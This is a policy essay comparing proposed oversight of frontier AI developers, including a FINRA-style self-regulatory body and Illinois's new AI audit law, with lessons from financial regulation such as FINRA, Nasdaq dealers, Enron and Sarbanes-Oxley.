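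Pay would make recruiting hard even without a cooling-off period. Wills suggests that governments can attract people by offering a chance to serve the public and real decision-making power. Congress lets the SEC and the bank regulators pay more than most federal agencies, and an AI supervisor would need at least the same freedom. Even then, its pay would not match the shares a leading AI company can offer. The supervisor might do better to recruit people who have already made their money in the industry, as long as they sell their shares first, and to train younger staff alongside them.

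### Keeping the companies' secrets

Wills warns that supervisors would attract hackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. Government examiners would also be outsiders with accounts on the company's systems.

Examiners should work only on the company's own systems. The company can then give each examiner a separate account that expires when a test ends, and log what the examiner does with it. Supervisors also have little need for some of a company's most valuable secrets, such as the details of its training methods, and could ask for them only when they had a specific reason.

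Working on the company's machines creates a new risk, because a dishonest company could watch what the examiners test and prepare the model for it. Examiners could reduce this risk by bringing their test questions on the day and checking the hash of the model's files.

### Discretion without an agreed measure

Even if supervisors need discretion, a company will want to know why officials delayed its model, and the public will want to know why they allowed another to be released. Under the current federal system, neither gets a good explanation. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the government reviews security risks in frontier models before release under a framework it shows only to the participating companies.

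Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a report on how a model helps with biological weapons could be dangerous. Bank supervisors also keep their findings and ratings confidential, to encourage frankness and avoid panic. As a result, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not know about its 31 open findings until after it failed. An AI supervisor could publish its standards and a short reason for each decision to block a model, leaving out the dangerous details. Companies could appeal to a judge with a security clearance. The supervisor could also publish how many serious findings each company had left open past their deadline, which would expose leniency without revealing what the findings were.

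Supervisors would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on this. The companies' own safety frameworks have not settled the question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who makes the decision.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a common hazard scale as a remedy. Government scientists and security agencies would have six months to define and publish levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. The scale is modeled on how US agencies classify nuclear facilities and set biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that handles a more dangerous virus needs stronger containment, and the requirements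 are public.

A scale like this would make decisions more consistent, but an AI model is harder to classify than a virus. Its abilities may depend on what tools it has, and researchers sometimes discover them months after release. Six months is enough to write a first version, which would then need frequent changes. The paper proposes testing the levels against real incidents. That would help, but there have been few incidents so far, and none of the worst kind.

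A scale could also make supervisors complacent. At Bear Stearns, the SEC's staff stopped asking for more once the bank had passed the agreed measure. A law that adopted a hazard scale should state that its safeguards are a minimum, and that supervisors can require more when they have specific evidence that the minimum is not enough.

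## FINRA and the plan for a similar body for frontier AI

Government supervisors earn much less than the people they supervise. The securities industry has partly solved this problem because brokerage firms pay for much of their own supervision through FINRA, which sets its own salaries. In 2026, a law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary all backed some version of a FINRA for frontier AI.

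### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a body that regulates its own industry under a government agency. It dates from 2007, when its predecessor, NASD, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. Brokers have nowhere else to register, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't move to a more lenient body.

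FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. On January 22, 2026, for example, FINRA proposed changes to its rules on underwriters' terms and on private placements, which are sales of securities to selected investors. The SEC issued its *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rules* (2026) five days later. Substantial changes go through public comment and often take a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

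FINRA also examines and disciplines its members. Suppose an examiner finds that a broker has been buying and selling shares in a widow's account every few days, mainly to earn commissions. FINRA's enforcement staff can settle with the broker or bring a complaint before a hearing panel. The panel can fine him, order him to repay her, suspend him or bar him from the industry for life. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

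FINRA (2026) keeps fines apart from its operating budget and restricts how it uses them. If it could spend fines freely, it would have a reason to impose more of them whenever money was short. According to Thomas, some critics see a conflict of interest despite these limits.

A board of governors heads FINRA. In July 2026 it had 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Member firms elect some of the industry governors. Under the rules in FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), each firm votes only for candidates in its own size category, so large firms can't choose who represents small ones.

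### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded there. Share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Dealers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many of Nasdaq's most heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. If every dealer used only even eighths, the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices could not be smaller than 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes would lose at least $250, when the loss could have been $125 if dealers had also used odd eighths.

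Any dealer could have won business by quoting an odd eighth, so the habit needed some enforcement to last. The SEC found that dealers pressured those who narrowed the gap. NASD was responsible for stopping this, but in August 1996 the SEC concluded that it had not adequately investigated violations or enforced its rules, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). NASD agreed to 14 undertakings. One reserved at least half of its board seats for people from outside the industry, and FINRA's present public majority grew out of that requirement.

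On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that majority. The board would have 13 to 20 members instead of 16 to 25, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and FINRA's chief executive. The industry could also hold a majority on the nominations, finance and regulatory policy committees, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve for nine consecutive years instead of six. FINRA is applying separately for relief from the 1996 undertaking on its board's composition.

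FINRA argues that circumstances have changed. NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and FINRA's professional staff now control enforcement decisions. The sale removed one conflict of interest, since FINRA no longer owns the market whose dealers it regulates. But the firms it regulates still fund it and elect some of its governors, and the SEC's 1996 findings were partly about such influence. The timing is awkward for anyone who wants to copy FINRA, because a public majority on the board is supposed to be a main defense against capture.

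### How the AI plan developed in 2026

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published his first article on April 29. His argument for an AI version of FINRA starts with competition. A company that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later and loses customers, so each company has a reason to cut corners even if all of them would prefer stricter standards. He cites Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If every developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose business by meeting it.

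Thomas suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that included every major frontier developer except xAI. The Forum already coordinates some of its members' work on risk, but it has no legal powers. Companies can decline to join, and members can leave when they like.

In June, two federal interventions gave the companies a reason to want a more orderly system. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought these measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

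The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and Anthropic's models returned on July 1. An executive order in June had called for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, nonetheless describes the result as licensing in practice.

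Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI regulation in June. Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". OpenAI argued for building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. He told the news site Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all praised his recommendations, although Altman and Musk are bitter rivals.

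Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street would help set the standards because banks were worried about AI-assisted hacking. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

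In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create an SRO for AI, but that the effort had stalled. On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, by the law professor Gadinis (2026). At a House hearing the next day, members of both parties pressed Bessent on their worries about AI, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026).

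The companies had meanwhile been holding their own talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that these began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on September 12 for companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

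By September 24 the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called their group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had explained how it would enforce these standards.

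The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December, and the federal version does not exist. The three main bills in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead.

A private body without legal backing lacks most of what makes FINRA effective. A developer that found the Authority's tests too strict could refuse to join, or leave, just as the investment banks could leave the SEC's voluntary program. If three competitors agreed to hold back a type of model until it passed a test, a fourth company or a customer might also accuse them of restricting supply in violation of antitrust law. Congress protected FINRA's members from that risk by writing the SRO system into law.

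### What Thomas would build

Thomas's July article gives the most detailed plan, which differs from the version Google and Hassabis support. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy and published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, is the source for the details of the 30-day review below.

| | FINRA | Google and Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
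| Who must take part | Every broker with retail customers | Nobody at first, then every company that releases a frontier model in the US | Every developer of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent technical experts | Independent governors outnumber industry ones by two or three |
| Money | Fees from members | The industry | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
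| Main check | Regular examinations | Up to 30 days of testing before release | Tests before release or internal use, and audits throughout a model's life |

**Membership.** A developer that rented 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach Thomas's threshold in about 58 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost roughly $140 million, so a company that could afford the training could probably afford to comply. The threshold has the same weakness as the one in California's SB 1047. Thomas would have the government supervisor revise it and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities. The SRO could advise but not decide, because its members would otherwise choose which competitors had to comply and which could vote.

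In April, Thomas proposed giving each company a seat on the board. By July he preferred that the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single firm could push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the winner. This would keep out anyone either group distrusted, but it would also let the companies reject tough candidates until a lenient one comes along. Thomas wants governors with the temperament of an activist investor rather than an eminent academic, but the companies seem to have little reason to vote for them.

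The supervisor could ask the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and write the rule itself if the SRO's proposal was inadequate. For example, after the Hugging Face break-in, it might have given the SRO 90 days to propose how companies must isolate their hacking tests. Thomas combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the SRO for the electricity grid to propose a standard but can't impose consequences if the proposal is poor, while the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. The companies would have a reason to meet the deadline, because they would prefer to write the rule themselves.

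The SRO's enforcement staff would audit how a developer chooses data, trains its models and monitors them in use. They would work separately from the people who design the tests. Most disputes would end in an agreement on what to fix. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines and orders to withdraw a model.

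Thomas uses $1 million a year as the benchmark pay for a good AI engineer. A 0.2% charge on $200 billion of computing a year would raise $400 million, enough to pay 300 such engineers and leave $100 million for tests. Computing suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so the SRO would not depend on a few large developers for its income. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate.

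Thomas also wants each developer to name safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could require a license for those who sign off on tests. Unlike OpenAI's dismissed researchers, an officer who refused to approve a bad test would then have a professional body to turn to and a credential to take to another company.

**Foreign and open-weight models.** Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules without a vote on them. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model in the United States until the SRO had certified it. The certification rule would work less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. Thomas proposes that the supervisor keep a register of approved open-weight models, tested at public expense. A hospital that wanted to use a Chinese open-weight model, for example, would check the register,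 then declare under penalty that it had not fine-tuned the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

Signing the declaration would be risky, because fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own discharge letters would need to repeat the safety tests to know whether its declaration was true. A register also wouldn't stop a determined individual. Thomas accepts this but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk.

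Thomas's plan needs an act of Congress, but he suggests a temporary version. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that met the group's standards.

The Google and Hassabis version would be quicker to start, and a month of outside testing is practical. According to Gadinis, the evaluator METR had a month's access to unreleased models at four companies at once in the spring of 2026. But that testing would come too late to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, whereas Thomas's tests would also cover models that only the developer's staff use.

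### Capture and industry money

Critics of an AI version of FINRA worry most about who would control it. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom have been senior AI officials at US agencies, compare companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. They also doubt that a majority of public governors is enough, because those governors can develop their own conflicts of interest over time.

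Their remedy is to use money from outside the industry to write the standards and have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Research institutions and nonprofits, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would carry out the evaluations. Companies would have to commit both money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. This would protect the standards better than Thomas's charge on computing, but it loses some of the appeal of the FINRA model because someone outside the industry would have to fund the standards every year.

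Thomas replies that every form of regulation can be captured, and that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see. He also argues that members want the SRO to scrutinize their rivals. A computer security rule, for example, might cost one developer far more than another, and a company that already complied would want the SRO to enforce it.

This is plausible where a rule affects companies differently, but the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too. Each could have gained by undercutting or reporting the others, yet for years they protected a practice that made them all money. AI developers may likewise share an interest in weak rules on the models they use internally, because those models speed up everyone's research. There are also far fewer of them, perhaps a dozen compared with FINRA's 3,000 members, and some own shares in others, as Google does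 in Anthropic. The independent governors should therefore be able to open an inquiry and hire staff for it without any industry votes.

Thomas is right that outsiders can watch an industry more easily when it has few firms. The frontier developers are well known, whereas Madoff could go unnoticed among thousands of brokers.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on past financial crises in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) to argue that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas's design partly meets this objection because the supervisor could write rules and punish developers itself, but the companies' own Authority doesn't meet it at all.

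### The constitutional limit on private regulators

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body in the United States may help the government regulate but may not regulate on its own authority. FINRA's rules can bind brokers because the SEC approves them.

The limits of FINRA's power to punish are less settled. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, of charging customers unreasonable fees, and later started a fast-track case to expel it for disobeying an order to stop. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any government official had reviewed the case. The court did not stop FINRA's other proceedings against the firm, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal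 in 2025.

An AI body would face the same problem if it ordered a developer to withdraw a model. In April, Thomas proposed letting the SRO suspend a model, but in July he left such orders to the supervisor, which is safer after *Alpine*. It could also be slower, which would matter if thieves were using a new model to break into hospital networks on a Saturday night. The law could let the SRO order a suspension that expired after 24 hours unless a government official confirmed it. A one-day pause would be much easier to defend in court than an expulsion, because the company could recover from it.

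Thomas would also let the AI supervisor change the SRO's rules from the start. The Federal Trade Commission at first lacked that power over a private authority that Congress had created for horse racing, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the authority for that reason. Congress gave the Commission the power within weeks, though courts later disagreed about the authority's power to enforce its rules.

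### A supervisor the president can fire

The supervisor's power over the SRO creates a political problem. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and argues that an AI regulator would too. He prefers a private body that sets standards, with outside auditors checking compliance. He says the regulator in the Treasury plan would report to a Treasury official, whereas Bloomberg had said in July that it would report to the SEC. The president could dismiss the person in charge under either arrangement.

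Thomas cites *Slaughter* as a reason to create an SRO. The president can't fire the governors of a private nonprofit, so they could stay on through a change of administration. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor would have to give reasons when it wrote or changed a rule, keep to listed subjects, and defend itself in court if the SRO sued.

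These protections are worth having, but they can't make the SRO fully independent, because the nondelegation doctrine requires the government to approve its rules. A hostile administration could leave the SRO's staff and existing tests in place and refuse to approve anything new. FINRA could function for a while without new rules because the basic duties of a broker change slowly, but an AI body's tests might be out of date within a year.

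The way the board is chosen can also affect whether its members count as government officers. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated members of the board that oversees auditors as officers and struck down a restriction on removing them. The SEC appoints that board, while FINRA's members and existing board choose its governors. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would name the first independent governors or set up a committee to choose them. If politicians were also involved in later appointments, a court might decide that these governors were officers too and that the president must be able to dismiss them.

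### Expertise and secrets

The SEC has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency, but as Thomas points out, it lacks the technical staff and security arrangements to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of the companies it would supervise under the Bessent plan also do not sell shares to the public.

Thomas would instead turn the testing side of CAISI into a separate agency within the Commerce Department, leaving its work on standards and foreign models where it is. He rejects other candidates, including the Energy Department, which has little experience as a regulator, and a wholly new agency, which could take years to set up. Commerce has traditionally promoted industry, which is poor preparation for supervising it, but Thomas thinks any agency's attitude will now follow the party in power.

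However, the plan relies on CAISI, which is fragile. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Without stable leadership, CAISI will struggle to overrule an SRO whose engineers earn $1 million a year.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that examining an AI model could easily produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has done. If intelligence agencies took control of the evaluating body to protect that information from spies, the public would learn very little, and allied governments might not trust the body's findings.

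Nguyen and colleagues recommend agreeing on three levels of disclosure before the first test. If evaluators found that a model could take over a common type of water pump, for example, the public would see a poor rating for cybersecurity. The developer would receive the test results needed to fix the model, and only people with security clearances would see how the attack on the pump worked. A small cleared group within the intelligence agencies could tell the evaluators which threats to look for without writing the tests. This seems workable, but requiring clearances would limit hiring, because foreign citizens generally can't get US clearances and many leading AI researchers are not American.

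To reassure other countries, Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and fund tests of issues such as privacy. For the longer term, Google proposes that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

### Approving what nobody can measure well

AI still has no equivalent of the formula for a broker's net capital, and Nguyen and colleagues give some reasons why measurement is hard. Models soon score so highly on many tests that the tests stop being informative, developers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a model can change after it passes. A certificate of safety from an official-sounding body could give customers more confidence than the evidence justifies, much as SEC examinations that missed Madoff's fraud reassured his clients.

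The plan is to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one date, and to say openly that early evaluations are provisional. For example, a certified process might require a developer to repeat its cyberattack tests whenever it gave a model a new tool. A single test before release can't ensure that this retesting happens.

But Knight Capital had processes too, and its chief executive certified them five months before the accident. An AI body that certified only processes could approve a company that carefully followed a useless procedure. The body should therefore keep trying to break the safeguards itself, including at companies that have already passed, and publish how often it succeeds.

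## Financial auditors after Enron and independent audits of AI developers

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts every year. The company pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. This arrangement failed so badly at Enron, an energy company, in 2001 that Congress rewrote the rules in 2002. Illinois has become the first state to require audits of AI developers. Its lawmakers faced many of the same questions, such as who picks the auditor, who pays it and who checks its work.

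### How Arthur Andersen failed

Enron ranked seventh among American companies by revenue before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 the firm's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

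Enron hid losses through contracts with entities that were supposed to be independent of it. Suppose it had bought shares in a technology company for $100 million and they had fallen to $40 million. Enron would normally have had to report a loss of $60 million. Instead, one of these entities would promise to make up the difference, and Enron would report no loss. But Enron's chief financial officer ran the partnership behind the entity, and the entity's main asset was Enron's own stock, so it couldn't pay if Enron's share price fell too. Contracts like this kept about $1 billion of losses out of Enron's accounts in little more than a year.

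Andersen approved the accounting. It had also charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on some of the deals, so it was partly checking its own work. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

That October, the SEC began asking Enron about the partnerships. Andersen's lead partner for Enron told his staff to follow the firm's policy on disposing of documents. They shredded papers and deleted emails for more than two weeks, and stopped only after the SEC sent Andersen a subpoena. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost its clients and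 almost all of its 85,000 employees.

### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, accountants had mostly policed themselves, with the large firms reviewing one another. The PCAOB registers the auditors of public companies, writes their auditing standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The SEC appoints the board, and public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so no company can cut its funding after a bad result.

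The act also limits what else an auditor can sell to a company it audits. The auditor may not keep the company's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. It can still do tax work if the company's audit committee agrees. This committee, made up of independent directors, now hires and pays the auditor and can dismiss it. The lead audit partner must hand over to someone else after five years. Independent directors don't guarantee good oversight. Enron's audit committee had as its chair a former dean of Stanford's business school who had taught accounting.

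Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify every annual and quarterly report, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for willfully certifying a false one. Such cases are hard to win. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this part of the act, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud.

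Section 404 of the act covers internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. A typical control is a rule that nobody can both approve a payment and send it. Managers must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also test them. If the payment rule were broken for 5% of payments, an auditor who checked 60 payments at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

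Congress also dealt with the shredding. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started yet, can go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the second rule isn't limited to accountants, it would already cover an AI developer's employee who deleted test results to obstruct such an investigation.

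### What the reforms achieved

Audit Analytics, a data company, counted about 1,800 corrections to published accounts in 2006 and fewer than 500 in 2019. The number had risen in the first years after the act, which was probably a good sign, because companies were testing their controls properly for the first time and finding old mistakes. The later fall is harder to interpret because the number of public companies also fell.

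Better evidence comes from comparing auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whom it couldn't. For years some foreign governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out, even though local firms audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. Their clients also manipulated their reported profits less. This suggests that auditors work harder when inspectors may review their work.

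The main complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley was the cost of Section 404. The SEC had predicted that a company would spend about $91,000 a year on its own assessment. A survey of 217 mostly large companies put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million, including the auditor's extra fees. Peter Iliev (2010) studied small companies above and below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold at which the rules first applied. He found that the rules roughly doubled audit fees and led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance reduced the companies' market value.

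In 2010 Congress permanently excused most companies below that line from the auditor's test. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that the exempt companies had saved $388 million in audit fees over eight years, but had lost $719 million in earnings because some did not report or fix their weaknesses. The exempt group may change again. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, the SEC has proposed sorting companies almost entirely by the value of their publicly held shares, and these categories also determine which companies need the test. The cost to small companies matters much less for AI, because an audit law can be limited to developers with very large revenues.

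Many audits are still poor. In 2024 the PCAOB found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits it inspected, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms the figure was 20%. A company's accounts can be right even when its auditor has too little evidence. Inspectors also seek out risky audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, cheated on its inspections by using confidential information from people it had hired from the PCAOB about which of its audits the inspectors would choose. Staff then reviewed the working papers for those audits. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle this and a separate case of cheating on training exams.

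The PCAOB has also struggled to keep political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The board's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%. The board continues under a new chair, Jim Logothetis (Hood 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). In June it asked for comments on which auditing standards to work on next (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB requests comments on standard setting*).

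### When the borrower pays for the rating

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have mostly paid for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and had the bonds rated. A bank that expected a low grade from one agency could go to another.

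In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that grade that year.

The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so the 2006 ratings alone can't show how much the fees mattered. The early 1970s provide better evidence, because Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P waited until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared bonds that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those that would bring in large fees.

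### What Illinois requires

With SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois became the third state with a safety law for large AI developers and the first to require a yearly audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026.

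The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins on January 1, 2028. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act settles most of the questions that Congress faced in 2002, though not always in the way Congress did.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that term. Owning shares clearly counts, but a developer might argue that a large consulting contract doesn't. The audit provisions don't list services the auditor is forbidden to provide, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. They also don't require the developer to change its auditor, or the auditor to change its lead partner, after a number of years.

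The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main section, which requires a published framework covering, among other things, how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The developer must follow its framework but decides most of what is in it. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". For company accounts, these are a large body of detailed rules, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI.

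The auditor gets everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may stop it from taking notes or keeping copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with almost no working papers, even without shredding like Andersen's. The PCAOB's inspections depend on such papers. It would be better to let the auditor keep full papers in a locked system at the developer's offices, where the developer could not change them and officials could read them later.

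In the report, the auditor must describe any important failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. A lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days the developer publishes a redacted copy and a summary, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer keeps the full version until five years after it withdraws the model.

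The audit provisions don't require any public body to register or inspect auditors, which is their biggest difference from Sarbanes-Oxley. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the developer is the first to judge this when it hires one.

Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For the smallest companies the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

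### Three other ways to organize AI audits

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small US exchange, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards for its listed companies. The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The outside examination goes well beyond what the exchange required in an earlier listing rule, which made companies write and publish policies on matters of long-term interest (SEC, *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425*, 2019).

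A listing rule is a contract that a company can refuse to sign. The company would most likely hire and pay the examiner, as it does its accountant, and the exchange can't search the company's offices, so the examiner would see only what the rule or the company allowed. The exchange's main penalty would be delisting the company. That would do little damage, because a company can be listed on a larger exchange at the same time, and its shares trade on all the exchanges, as LTSE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. For the same reason, a developer that wanted to prove it was careful could add the listing without giving up its place on Nasdaq.

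Gadinis's proposal for an independent standards board and outside auditors addresses the lack of a standard. In September 2026, he noted that California had just registered inspectors, and he asked what standard they were supposed to apply. His model is the history of international accounting rules. Accountants' associations founded a committee in 1973 that wrote the rules for more than 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize the rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The new members worked full-time, gave up their jobs at other firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

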